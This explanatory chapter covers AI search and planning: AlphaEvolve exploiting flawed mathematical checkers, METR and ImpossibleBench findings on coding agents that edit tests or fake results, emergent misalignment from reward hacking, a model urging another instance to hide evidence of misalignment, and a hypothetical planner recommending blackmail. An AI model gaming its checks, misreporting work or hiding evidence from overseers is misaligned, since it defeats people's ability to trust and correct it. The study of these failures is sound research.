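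The proof again uses the point where the agent changes its choice. Suppose a robot can push a sticky door ten times, and must commit at the start to one of two goals: the door opens at most r times, or it opens more than r times. The robot should choose "more than r" when r is small and "at most r" when r is large. If it first prefers "at most r" when r is 7, each push opens the door with a probability of roughly 0.65 to 0.74.

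Richens and colleagues tested a version of this method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error in the recovered probabilities still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

They also proved that an agent that only has to achieve the best immediate outcome doesn't need such a model. Its choices show which action is most likely to work next, but don't usefully narrow down the probabilities. The theorem assumes that the agent can see the full state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses this restriction.

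Coping with a changed environment takes more knowledge than reaching new goals in a familiar one. An agent planning for a new goal may only need to know how often matches and traffic jams occur together after each of its actions. It also needs to know whether matches cause jams if it is to predict what happens when someone cancels a match.

The shortest-route network could reach new destinations, but each trip had a single goal, so n was 1 and the formula places no limit on the error. For deeper goals, the maximum error would be zero, because every move in the simplified Manhattan has only one possible result and P is therefore always 0 or 1. A planner that met the theorem's conditions there would have to encode every street correctly. The random-walk network's accurate map and its success on detours fit this prediction but do not test it, because the experiments covered only a small part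 of the goals that the theorem requires.

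## AI-written programs scored by an automatic checker

A computer can quickly check whether a list of directions follows real streets and reaches its destination, even when finding a good route is hard. Many problems in mathematics and programming also have solutions that are hard to find but quick to check. An AI system can propose thousands of solutions, and a checker can score them all before a person looks at any of them. The solutions this search finds therefore depend heavily on what the checker measures.

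### How AlphaEvolve searches

AlphaEvolve, a system developed at Google DeepMind, uses a language model to write programs that build mathematical objects. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried it on 67 problems. The method resembles the genetic algorithm behind Thompson's tone detector, but a language model makes the changes:

1. A person writes the checker and supplies a few simple programs to start from.
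2. AlphaEvolve selects some of the higher-scoring programs and passes them to the language model, along with any advice from the user.
3. The language model rewrites them.
4. The checker scores the new versions, and the best ones become the starting material for the next round.

Searching among programs may favour orderly solutions. Suppose the task is to join 50 points with as many lines as possible without making a triangle or a four-sided loop. A conventional search adds or removes one line at a time, and can get stuck on a messy network that no single change improves. The best network, the Hoffman–Singleton graph, can be built by a short program, but most of the messy ones probably can't.

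Language models are slow compared with a search that changes one line at a time, so Georgiev and colleagues usually had AlphaEvolve write programs that did the searching. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, and it received the score of the best object it produced. One call to the language model could therefore lead to tests of millions of objects. The final object often came from a chain of specialised programs that are hard to interpret, but people can still study the object itself.

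Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solutions to 23 of the 67 problems, matched them on 36 and did worse on the rest. Gómez-Serrano told the magazine that an expert could have obtained any one of the results in a few months. His team got comparable results in a day or two, without being experts in many of the fields.

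### One good object or a rule for every size

Georgiev and colleagues call it search mode when AlphaEvolve looks for a single object of a given size. One task was to fit 11 cubes of side 1 into the smallest possible cube. AlphaEvolve reduced the best known side length from about 2.912 to 2.895. The checker penalised overlapping cubes heavily enough that overlaps never improved the final score.

A valid packing stays valid, because it doesn't depend on hardware or an opponent that could change. But a packing of 11 cubes doesn't show how to pack 12. A valid packing can also be inelegant. AlphaEvolve's record-setting packing of hexagons was surprisingly not quite symmetrical, and a mathematician later refined it.

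In generalizer mode, the program receives a size n and has to build a solution for it, and the checker averages the results over many values of n. This is the earlier remedy of scoring candidates in several environments, with each size as an environment. A simple test was the puzzle of how far a stack of n identical blocks can lean over the edge of a table. Within one or two rounds AlphaEvolve had the correct rule, which gives a maximum overhang of

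½ × (1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/n) block widths.

With four blocks the overhang is about 1.04 block lengths, so the whole top block is beyond the edge. The rule works for any number of blocks, but the puzzle is well known, so the language model may have reproduced the answer from its training data, even though the prompt hid much of the context.

AlphaEvolve also found a new general rule, for building Kakeya sets. Take a three-dimensional grid with p points along each side, where p is a prime number and lines that leave one side re-enter at the opposite side. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and the aim is to use as few points as possible. For every prime that is one more than a multiple of four, AlphaEvolve's rule gives a set with at most

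¼p³ + ⅞p² − ⅛ points.

For p = 5, that is 53 of the grid's 125 points. The previous best formula had the same first two terms, so the improvement is small.

The checker tested the rule only on a selection of primes. A second AI system, Deep Think, then wrote a proof for all primes, and a third, AlphaProof, translated it into a form that a computer can verify. The four-dimensional proof was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the researchers had to check it themselves.

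AlphaEvolve's two modes performed differently on a problem about thin triangles. Each of n triangles leans at its own fixed angle, and the task is to slide them sideways so that together they cover as little area as possible. A published method by Keich works when n is a power of two. In search mode, AlphaEvolve took one or two hours to find irregular arrangements that beat Keich's method at particular values of n. The rules it produced in generalizer mode did worse than Keich's for large n.

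Given Keich's method as a suggested starting point, AlphaEvolve extended it to other values of n. The covered area jumped when n was just above a power of two, where the program placed an extra triangle far from the others. Further prompting reduced the jumps.

Georgiev and colleagues found that programs generalised better when AlphaEvolve saw earlier solutions only for small n. The grid-navigation agents described earlier also generalised better with less information.

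Testing many sizes does not help if all of them are too small. In one problem, AlphaEvolve had to choose a set of N numbers modulo a prime p, where N is the square root of p rounded down, so that adding or multiplying pairs from the set gives few different results. The best known method gives about N^1.5 results. For primes near a billion, where N is about 31,600, AlphaEvolve's sets gave slightly fewer.

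The authors concluded that the improvement would disappear for larger sets. AlphaEvolve's construction resembled an old one for whole numbers, in which the exponent is 2 − c/log(log N) for some constant c. As N grows, this exponent rises extremely slowly towards 2, which is worse than 1.5. Doubling log(log N) from its value at N = 31,600 would take a set of more than 10⁴⁶ numbers, so no practical test could have shown the trend, and it was found only through a mathematical analysis of the program's method.

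*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), another study that used AlphaEvolve, also notes that in its own results, success on a finite set of tests suggests a general rule, but a mathematician still has to prove it.

### Loopholes in mathematical checkers

AlphaEvolve sometimes raised its score by exploiting flaws in the checker, which Georgiev and colleagues call a "cheating phenomenon". It did so on the first problem they tried, which concerned the overlap between a function and a shifted copy of itself. They let AlphaEvolve propose any function, and their checker estimated the areas under the curves numerically. AlphaEvolve always eventually proposed a highly irregular function that made the estimates badly wrong and got an impossibly high score. In later problems of this kind, they allowed only step functions with steps of fixed width, whose areas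 are easy to calculate.

Another loophole came from a mistake in geometry. The problem was to find the smallest possible share of triangles in a large network with a given share of the possible connections. AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 example networks. The checker plotted each as a point, with connections on the horizontal axis and triangles on the vertical axis, then joined neighbouring points with straight lines and gave a higher score for a smaller area underneath.

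But parts of the true curve bulge upward, and a straight line between two points on one of these parts runs below the curve, through combinations that no network can have. AlphaEvolve spaced its points to cut off as much of the bulges as possible, so its area came out smaller than the true minimum. The error was recognisable because mathematicians already knew the exact curve.

The corrected checker used only what each example network guarantees. Removing connections never creates triangles, and adding connections increases the share of triangles by at most three times the share of connections added. So a network with 60 per cent of the possible connections and 20 per cent of the possible triangles proves that the minimum share of triangles is at most 20 per cent at any lower density of connections, and at most 23 per cent when 61 per cent of connections are present. The area under these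 limits is never smaller than the area under the true curve. With this score, AlphaEvolve converged on the correct curve.

Other fixes blocked a loophole in advance. One problem is to find how many infinitely long cylinders of equal radius can all touch one another. A program could have exploited rounding errors by making the cylinders nearly parallel, so the checker required all the contacts to lie inside a box 100 units wide. AlphaEvolve then found an arrangement of seven cylinders with a total error of around 10⁻²³, but for eight it could not get the error below 0.003. In a problem about distances between the corners of a polygon, a program could have scored well without solving the problem by moving some corners very close together. The checker therefore divided each error by the square of the shortest side, so errors counted for more when that side was short.

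Rounding errors can also be removed after the search. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), AlphaEvolve helped to tighten a bound on how quickly computers can multiply large matrices. The researchers converted the solution to exact fractions and recalculated everything from those. They replaced each logarithm with a fraction, rounded in the direction that could not make the bound look better than it was.

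*Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) describes a way to spot faults in the tests. The researchers recorded several kinds of failure separately and plotted how each program behaved on a reference case, which helped them notice when a perfect score came from weak tests or a defect in the scoring.

An unexpected result can also reveal a human mistake. In a problem about polynomials, Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve to rule out every pair of constants outside a region they had derived. It could not rule out some pairs because the researchers had overlooked what one condition in the problem implied. The result led them to conjecture two new inequalities, which another mathematician later proved.

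### Coding agents that game their tests

Mathematicians can often state exactly what counts as a solution and then fix a checker that doesn't match that definition. Software is harder to check because tests cover only some of what a program is supposed to do. Coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs in a loop, can often also read the tests or the scoring program.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) documents what some agents did with that access. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses "reward hacking" to mean getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring or the task set-up instead of doing the task. In one case, OpenAI's model o3 was asked to write a fast routine for a graphics processor. Its program returned the correct answer that the scoring program had already calculated, and interfered with the timing so that it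 appeared almost infinitely fast.

Reward hacking was much more common on some tasks than on others. METR found it in 0.7 per cent of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad collection of tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of at least 30 per cent. In one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that the rate was higher on RE-Bench because o3 could see the whole scoring function, but the tasks may also have been harder, and the software that ran the agent was different.

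The true rates may be higher. METR looked for cheating on RE-Bench by inspecting unusually high scores, and on HCAST by having another language model read the transcripts, followed by human review. When it tried both methods on the same runs of an older model, both caught two cases, the transcript review alone caught two more, and the score check alone caught one. Since each method missed cases that the other caught, both may have missed others.

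Older programs that exploited errors in games had no information about what their designers wanted, but o3 could often describe what was wanted. After o3 planned to cheat on one task, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its actions were acceptable.

Instructions not to cheat had almost no effect in the one task where METR tested them. Even when the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20 attempts. METR acknowledges that the scenario was contrived and that the model could probably recognise this.

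People who attempted METR's tasks could earn money for high scores, yet METR knew of only one who had cheated in this way. The comparison is not entirely fair, because people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting their clock late, and occasionally used them.

### ImpossibleBench

It is often hard to tell a clever solution from a cheat by reading the code. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by making the tests contradict the instructions. If the instructions ask for a function that doubles its input, a test might require it to turn 2 into 5. A program that follows the instructions fails that test, so an agent whose program passes all the tests has ignored the instructions.

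The researchers altered tasks from two existing benchmarks. LiveCodeBench contains short, self-contained programming problems, and SWE-bench contains real bugs in large software projects. In the "one-off" version of each task, they changed the expected result of a single test. In the "conflicting" version, they kept the original test and added a second one with a different expected result for the same input.

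A language model wrote the altered tests. For SWE-bench, the researchers ran them against the known correct solution and against unchanged code, and discarded any that either passed. This removed 8.8 per cent of the one-off versions and 3.4 per cent of the conflicting ones. Agents could submit up to ten times. They could read and edit the tests, although the instructions prohibited editing.

GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9 per cent of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 54 per cent of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 50 per cent and o3 49 per cent. More capable models generally cheated more, but newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

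Some agents edited the tests, and some wrote code that recognised a particular test, gave different answers when the same question was repeated, or changed how the computer compared two values. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 regularly used all four approaches.

These rates come from prompts that the researchers refined to discourage cheating. The strictest one told the agent to stop and explain if it found a faulty test. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, this prompt reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 92 to 1 per cent, and o3's from above 85 to 33 per cent. The loosest prompt asked agents both to follow the specification and to pass every test, so some of the cheating may have come from confusion about the request. But both models cheated more than 85 per cent of the time even when the prompt did not mention passing the tests.

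A stricter prompt reduced cheating much less on SWE-bench, where GPT-5's cheating rate was 66 per cent with a looser prompt and 54 per cent with a strict one. Together with METR's result, this suggests that the effect of a prompt is brittle, and that testing it only on small problems may be misleading.

Zhong and colleagues tried several other changes on the SWE-bench tasks:

- Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost zero, but agents also solved fewer of the original tasks.
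- Making the tests read-only preserved ordinary performance and stopped agents from editing them, though other kinds of cheating remained.
- Allowing several submissions raised the average success rate on the original tasks from 80 to 83 per cent, but also raised cheating on the conflicting tasks from 33 to 38 per cent.
- Letting agents stop and ask for human help reduced cheating on the conflicting tasks from 54 to 9 per cent for GPT-5 and from 49 to 12 per cent for o3. It helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

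The last change suggests that much of the OpenAI models' cheating happened because the set-up kept prompting them to retry an impossible task. Ordinary software projects also contain faulty tests, so the problem can arise outside artificial benchmarks. But ImpossibleBench measures what agents do when they cannot succeed honestly, so its rates do not show how often they cheat on tasks they could solve.

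Language models detected 86 to 89 per cent of the cheating attempts on the LiveCodeBench tasks, but only 42 to 65 per cent on the more complex SWE-bench tasks.

### How cheating affects capability estimates

When a model cheats often, evaluators can no longer tell how capable it is. METR (2026) had this problem in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which it detected cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

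METR was trying to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is the task length at which its estimated success rate is 50 per cent. Task length is the time a person would need, not how long the model runs, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. The test uses over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, and models succeed less often as tasks get longer.

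Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 20 hours. It completes four honestly, cheats in three and fails three. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 57 per cent if the cheating attempts are dropped, and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. The first figure suggests a horizon below 20 hours, while the other two suggest a longer one.

For GPT-5.6 Sol the differences were much larger.

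| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The first row uses METR's standard method and would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer. This estimate could be too low, because the model might have been able to do some of the tasks honestly even though it cheated on them, or too high, if METR missed some of the cheating and counted it as success. The interval in the second row is so wide because dropping the attempts that involved cheating left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The estimate in the third row is far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably, and it includes credit for work the model did not do.

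METR warned that none of the figures is a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. It relied instead on other benchmark scores, supplied by OpenAI, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far ahead of existing models at software and research tasks. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, but METR says this review did not change its conclusions.

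### Brittle exploits and a general habit

Many of the exploits in these tests were brittle. A program that copies an answer from the scoring program fails once that answer is out of reach, and a program that recognises one test can't use that trick on another. The habit of looking for exploits can be much more robust, because an agent can look for a new weakness in each environment. Similarly, defences that stopped one attack on KataGo left it open to new ones.

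In one of METR's tasks, agents had to write software for solving programming problems. They often assumed that the answers were stored somewhere and wrote code to read them, but no answers were stored. METR still counted this as reward hacking because the models may have learned the behaviour in training. It also notes that its evaluations don't reward models for their scores, so any cheating there probably carries over from training that did reward high scores.

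Whether a model cheats on tests still depends on the conditions. GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of one set of impossible tasks and 2.9 per cent of another. However, the habit may also carry over to behaviour other than cheating on tests.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), researchers at Anthropic gave a language model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning in real training environments where cheating could earn a high score. The model learned to cheat. It also began to misbehave in ways the training had not rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users, pretending to share its developers' aims and trying to sabotage research code.

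Standard safety training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in similar conversations, but the model still misbehaved when working as an agent. The safety training therefore generalised less widely than the misbehaviour it was meant to correct. More varied safety training worked better, as did preventing the cheating.

Another successful remedy, inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared, probably because the model no longer learned to associate its cheating with breaking rules or deceiving people. So what generalises from an exploit depends partly on how the training presents it. The researchers had deliberately taught the model about exploits and chosen environments that allowed them, so the experiment shows that such generalisation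 can happen but doesn't measure how common it is.

GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour went beyond cheating on tests. Incidents that OpenAI shared with METR included attempts to tell another instance of the model to hide evidence of misalignment, meaning aims or behaviour that its developers did not intend. METR does not trace these incidents to cheating learned in training. It was reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported them, and would be more worried if a future model showed far fewer, because that model might have learned to evade detection.

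## Predicting and checking the plans of a more capable system

A transcript shows what a coding agent did, but only afterwards. People who rely on a system more capable than themselves also want to know in advance what it will do and whether its plan will work.

### Predicting results without predicting moves

According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in domains too complicated for perfect play. (Arbital was an online reference work on mathematics and AI safety.) Someone who always knew where the chess computer Deep Blue would move could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. The principle is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who met this problem when he tried to write about a mind much more intelligent than any human. The editor John Campbell rejected the story, telling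 him that no one could write it.

The principle is about what people can predict with limited time and computing power. One reader objected that a person could predict every move Deep Blue made by working through its program on paper. But Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person examining one position a second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search.

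The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky added that people can become more confident about a stronger agent's result even as they become less confident about its moves. *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates this with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Before each turn, an observer gives a probability for every move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using those probabilities. The observer therefore has the same forecast for each program's next move but very different forecasts of the game's result.

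Suppose the observer gives a strange pawn move a probability of 1 per cent. If Deep Blue plays it, the observer should conclude that the move is probably better than it looked, because Deep Blue rated it above every alternative. If RandomBlue plays it, the move was probably an unlucky random draw, and the observer should expect RandomBlue to lose sooner.

Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its moves against Kasparov, but Yudkowsky's *Vingean reflection* (2016) points out that they knew how it searched the game tree, so they could justifiably believe that it was trying to win and was reasoning effectively. The same approach applies to an AI system that designs its successor. The system cannot list the successor's actions in advance, so it has to approve the design using statements that hold for whatever action the successor chooses.

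### Why the result is predictable only for robust plans

An observer who forecasts a result without knowing the plan is assuming that the plan will work in the real environment. Brittleness measures how risky that assumption is. If all we know is that the real environment e belongs to the set E, then

J(s, e) ≥ J(s, e₀) − brittleness of s over E.

The probe recipe for bread scored 8.5 at home and had a brittleness of 0.5 over ovens that run up to 20 degrees hot or cold. We can therefore promise a loaf that scores at least 8 without knowing which of those ovens the baker will use. For the timer recipe we can promise only a 4, and we need to know the actual oven's temperature to make a better forecast. To forecast how a recorded speedrun will play out, we may need to know the console's starting memory and the exact timing of its audio chip.

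Predicting a brittle plan therefore requires an accurate model of the quirk it depends on. A more capable agent may have such a model when the people watching it do not. The plan would then seem to them bound to fail, like the ones King described in the 2023 dispute, and they could not tell whether the agent had found a real weakness or made a mistake.

A system's general skill is not enough to predict whether it will beat a particular opponent. KataGo's record against professionals would have justified a confident forecast that it would beat an amateur, but it lost to an amateur who knew the cyclic attack. Forecasting a Deep Blue win was safer against the opponents it actually faced, though nobody proved that no similar attack on it existed.

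### Solutions nobody anticipated

We may correctly predict that an agent will achieve its goal, but that goal may differ from what its designers intended. Yudkowsky calls one such gap an unforeseen maximum. Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* gives the example of designers who tell an AI to produce smiles, expecting it to do so by making people happy. The AI could produce far more smiles by converting all the matter within reach into tiny molecular smiley faces. The designers chose this measure because some pleasant options score well on it, and they overlooked an unpleasant option that scores higher.

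The Alignment Forum version of *Unforeseen maximum* gives a real example. In 2009 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested that the best and most moral goal for an AI was to keep improving its compression of its sensory data. He expected this to motivate activities such as science, since a physical law summarises many observations in a few symbols. But a machine could make much larger gains in compression by encrypting an endless string of zeros, observing the result as apparent noise, and then looking up the key.

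People often test a proposed goal by thinking of outcomes they like and checking that those score well. To find an unforeseen maximum, they would have to look for other outcomes that score higher. Arbital's *Missing the weird alternative* lists regular doses of heroin among the ways to get more smiles than ordinary happiness produces.

Edge instantiation is a more specific version of the problem. According to Arbital's *Edge instantiation*, the highest-scoring solution to many problems lies at an extreme edge of what is possible, where it may look like a very unnatural example of what people wanted. If a score keeps rising in some direction, the best option is as far in that direction as the constraints allow. The simulated gripper described earlier pressed with exactly 2.5 newtons because it would have dropped the object with any less force. An optimum at such an edge has no margin on that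 side, so a small error in the constraint can make it fail.

Yudkowsky also uses the term "context disaster" for cases where a system behaves well during development but badly later, when it has more options or greater ability. The new options can include an X′ that was unavailable during testing.

These arguments concern very capable systems, but much weaker searches have already found unforeseen maxima. Go-Explore collected gems indefinitely in a room that players were supposed to leave, and AlphaEvolve proposed functions that made its checker's estimates badly wrong. Arbital also hypothesises that edge instantiation resists patching, so that each repair leaves another strange extreme to find. This is harder to assess. AlphaEvolve's users successfully repaired several checkers, but they could state exactly what counted as a solution, and nobody can define a happy person that exactly.

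### Plans chosen for their ratings

In one popular design for an AI planner, an actor proposes plans and an evaluator predicts how good each one would be. If the actor aims only for a high rating, it gains as much from a plan that the evaluator overrates as from a plan that is good. This problem arises whether the evaluator is a person, a neural network or a formula, even without any tampering with the evaluator.

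A child whose mother wants him to work hard could learn to value hard work, or to value her belief that he is working hard. At first he would behave much the same either way. But suppose the mother has a crush on the gym teacher and unconsciously rates her son's day higher when he spends time near the teacher. A clever child who cares only about her rating will work less and visit the gym more, while a child who values the work itself has no reason to exploit her bias, even if he knows about it.

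Even when the goal is as simple as making diamonds, an evaluator that predicts how many a plan will produce can be wrong about some plans, and a wide enough search will find them. One proposed remedy is to improve the evaluator as the actor improves, because judging a plan is usually easier than inventing one. That advantage may disappear when the actor knows how the evaluator works and designs plans to exploit its errors.

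Another remedy, quantilisation, limits how hard the actor optimises. The actor draws plans from some ordinary distribution, such as plans that people might write, and picks at random from the top-rated fraction q. If a share b of the ordinary plans is harmful, the chance of picking a harmful one is at most b/q, because harmful plans can make up no more than that share of the top group even if they all get high ratings. With one harmful plan in a million and q = 1 per cent, the chance is at most 1 in 10,000. An actor that always took the highest-rated of a million plans could pick a harmful one most of the time. It is difficult to find a distribution in which harmful plans are that rare and useful ones are common enough.

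A more radical response is to avoid building agents that aim for high ratings. People usually use their judgement to choose between a few plans, without searching for whatever plan would most impress them. If someone is in a bad mood while considering one of three research projects, they may misjudge it and make a slightly worse choice, but the result is unlikely to be disastrous. The optimizer's curse is also weaker with fewer options. The expected overestimate was 0.85 standard deviations with three options in the earlier example, and would be about 4.9 with a million.

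Critics reply that any capable agent needs a planner, which searches for actions that the agent's own values score highly. If those values contain mistakes, the search will find them. Whenever the agent finds a trick that earns an undeserved high score, its trainers can correct its values to remove that trick. But by then the agent has already been rewarded for trying tricks, so the habit may survive training.

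Defenders of the alternative design accept that such an agent can make mistakes, including fatal ones, and that other people can deceive it, but they deny that it would look for flaws in its own values. They argue that if training mostly rewarded it for making real diamonds, it would have learned to think about geology and had little reason to learn to think about how to fool its own diamond detector. Critics answer that the agent would not see the new plan as a trick. If the agent's values led it to count an imitation as a diamond in an unfamiliar environment, making imitations would look to it like a good way to make diamonds.

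The disagreement is partly about whether a system can search for highly rated plans without exploiting the evaluator's errors. Evidence from coding agents supports the critics to some extent, since the models METR tested kept cheating in tests that did not reward them for their scores. But more search does not always make an evaluator's errors worse. KataGo also searches for positions that its network rates highly, yet more search reduced its losses to the cyclic attack. Looking further ahead let the program check some of its estimates against later positions, which the rules of chess or Go determine exactly. An evaluator that rates a long real-world plan once, before anything has happened, cannot check its estimates this way.

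### Subgoals that many plans share

Observers who cannot predict a stronger agent's moves may still be able to predict some of its intermediate goals, because many different plans need them. The same idea helps people plan in a field where they expect surprises.

A student who wants to become a doctor can follow a fixed sequence of courses and examinations. Someone who wanted to build a solid-state amplifier in 1940 had no such sequence, because the existing theories did not work and nobody knew which of their assumptions was wrong. Developing methods that nearly every design would need made more sense than committing to a single design. Such methods included quick ways to build prototypes from unusual materials and ways to see the electric fields inside them. They might have revealed the need for very pure silicon, which turned out to be an important part of the solution.

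If only one of four equally likely designs will work, a step specific to one design has a 25 per cent chance of being useful, while a step that three of them share has a 75 per cent chance. A planner who works on shared steps can treat the plans as predictions of what might happen and replace them without losing most of the work. This protects only against surprises that affect the plans differently. If all four designs rely on the same false assumption, the shared step may be useless too.

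Yudkowsky applied similar reasoning to machines built by unknown designers. *Vingean uncertainty* notes that someone who found an alien machine with superconducting cables could guess that it moved electrical power efficiently, even without knowing what the power was for. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of very different goals to lead to the same subgoals.

### Robust plans can be harmful

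Money, computing power and influence are useful for many goals, and they remain useful after most surprises. An agent that wants its plan to still work if conditions change therefore has a reason to acquire them, whatever its final goal.

In one discussion of AI planning, a system has to recommend the plan most likely to beat a chess grandmaster. A list of good moves could fail if the person playing them has a heart attack or ignores the advice. Blackmailing the grandmaster is more robust because it works even if the person plays badly. The person asks him how his trip to Madrid went, he realises that his opponent knows about his affair, and he loses on purpose.

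Chess engines beat grandmasters even though they search only legal moves, which rules out tactics such as blackmail. So a search that excludes harmful actions altogether can sometimes still perform very well. It is less clear whether this approach can work for harder tasks, such as running a company or designing new technology, because those tasks require actions in the wider world and nobody can list all the harmful ones.

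Robustness, as defined here, measures only whether the score stays high, so it reflects harm only if the score does. It can even make a bad plan worse. If the set E includes people's attempts to stop the plan, a plan that is robust over E keeps going despite them. Users therefore need to decide which interventions should make a plan fail before they ask for a robust one.

### Many unreliable attempts

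In the 2023 dispute, one commenter expected a capable agent to avoid chaotic plans. This is reasonable if the agent has only one attempt, failure would have serious consequences, and a less chaotic plan exists.

Another commenter pointed out that an agent could try a dozen unlikely plans at once and would need only one to succeed. Mass email scams work in this way, since they make money even though almost everyone ignores them. If each of 12 plans has a 10 per cent chance and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

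1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 0.72.

The plans may instead share a weakness. Suppose all twelve need the same communications network, which has a 50 per cent chance of staying up, and each plan has a 20 per cent chance of succeeding if the network stays up. Each plan still has a 10 per cent chance overall, but the chance that at least one works falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.8¹²), or about 47 per cent. Early failures could also alert people who would then block the remaining attempts.

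A speedrunner can rely on tricks that work one time in ten because reloading a saved state takes little time or effort. An agent in the real world can use such tricks only where attempts take little effort and failures have few consequences, which may be the case when it sends messages or probes computer networks. Observers should therefore expect a capable agent to use brittle plans as well as robust ones, and a series of clumsy failures is not good evidence that the agent is harmless.

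### Training for simple, reliable plans

If exploits tend to be brittle, training could discourage them by penalising strategies that stop working after a slight change. A small experiment with language models tested a version of this idea. Reinforcement learning normally makes a word more likely whenever it raises the expected score. The modified method did this only when the gain was modest. It made a word less likely when the gain was disproportionately large, because such a word was probably a shortcut.

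The experimenter trained 50 models with the usual method and 50 with the modified method to write cheerful text about philosophers. Ordinary text could score up to about 0.5, but a deliberate flaw in the scoring gave a 1 to any text containing the word "Nietzsche". Models trained with the usual method used the word in 85 per cent of their texts, compared with 26 per cent for the modified method. On a score without that flaw, the two groups did about equally well.

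The method may have delayed the exploit more than it prevented it, since scores under the modified method also rose, late in training, into the range reachable only with the bonus word. The test also suited the method unusually well, because the exploit was a single word and the method penalises single words. The experimenter agreed that larger models and more realistic scoring errors would make a better test.

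In the discussion that followed, one critic doubted that harmful plans are always precise and good ones always tolerate errors, convenient as that would be, because some problems have only complicated, unreliable solutions and there may be simple, reliable ways for an agent to seize control of its own reward. A supporter replied that the preference was a rule of thumb, and that simple plans are also easier for people to understand. The experimenter thought seizing the reward would usually be brittle, because an agent that got four out of five steps right would gain little. The critic suspected that penalising brittleness without checking the results would produce either a robust but unintelligent agent or one that seized its reward and corrected its mistakes along the way.

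Another participant argued that a plan's brittleness depends on who carries it out. Consider a pilot who can try to land on an aircraft carrier, for 100 points, or ditch safely in the sea, for 0. A crash costs 1,000 points. If p is the chance of a good landing, trying to land is worthwhile only if

100p − 1,000(1 − p) > 0,

which requires p to be above about 91 per cent. A pilot who needs ten seconds to react cannot correct a late mistake and should ditch. For one who reacts in a tenth of a second, landing may be the safe choice. Cheating in an examination changes in the same way. A tired student who cheats is likely to be caught, but someone who far outclasses the teacher can make a mistake and still get away with it.

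Any method that relies on exploits being brittle is seriously limited, because more of a system's exploits will look like robust plans as the system gets better at recovering from errors.

### Four checks on a plan

People can check a machine's plan without predicting every step. They can list the conditions it depends on, then change those conditions and see what happens. Thompson found the 32 cells that his circuit needed by holding the others at a fixed value, one at a time. Singh and Kanjilal shuffled their robot's list of positions and confirmed that the robot used it.

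Such a list can include only conditions that someone has thought of. Before the evolved radio, few engineers would have listed the computers elsewhere in the laboratory as part of an oscillator. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* gives a more extreme example, in which someone from the eleventh century examines the blueprint for a modern air conditioner. Even a complete explanation of the parts would not help them much if they did not know that a gas cools as it expands. According to the article, this difficulty is likely in domains with rules that people have not yet discovered, and human psychology is one such rich domain.

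The planner itself could help with the list. Richens and Everitt's theorem implies that an agent that performs well under enough different changes has information about what causes what. Its answers would still need testing, because it might not report that information accurately.

Changing the listed conditions one at a time misses the effects of changing several together. In robot models, combined changes reduced performance more than the separate results predicted. A plan with 20 conditions has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so testers usually have to test only a sample of the combinations.

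Rerunning a plan on fresh copies of its environment shows whether it depends on one device or on leftovers from an earlier run. Running Thompson's circuit on a second chip exposed a weakness, and playing a recording on a real console shows whether it needs the emulator's starting memory. But copies share whatever their makers built into all of them, including mistakes, so this test can't show whether a plan depends on those shared features. A plan to reorganise a company would have to be tested in simulations, because there is no second company to practise on.

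The fourth check is to search deliberately for failures. If a plan fails in one condition in a million, random testing needs about 700,000 trials for an even chance of finding the problem. A search that learns from near misses may find it much sooner, as the attackers did with KataGo. A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. KataGo's nine-round defender had learned to beat every attacker from its training and still lost to new ones. Such a search also gives no failure rate, since it shows only that one searcher with a certain budget found no failure.

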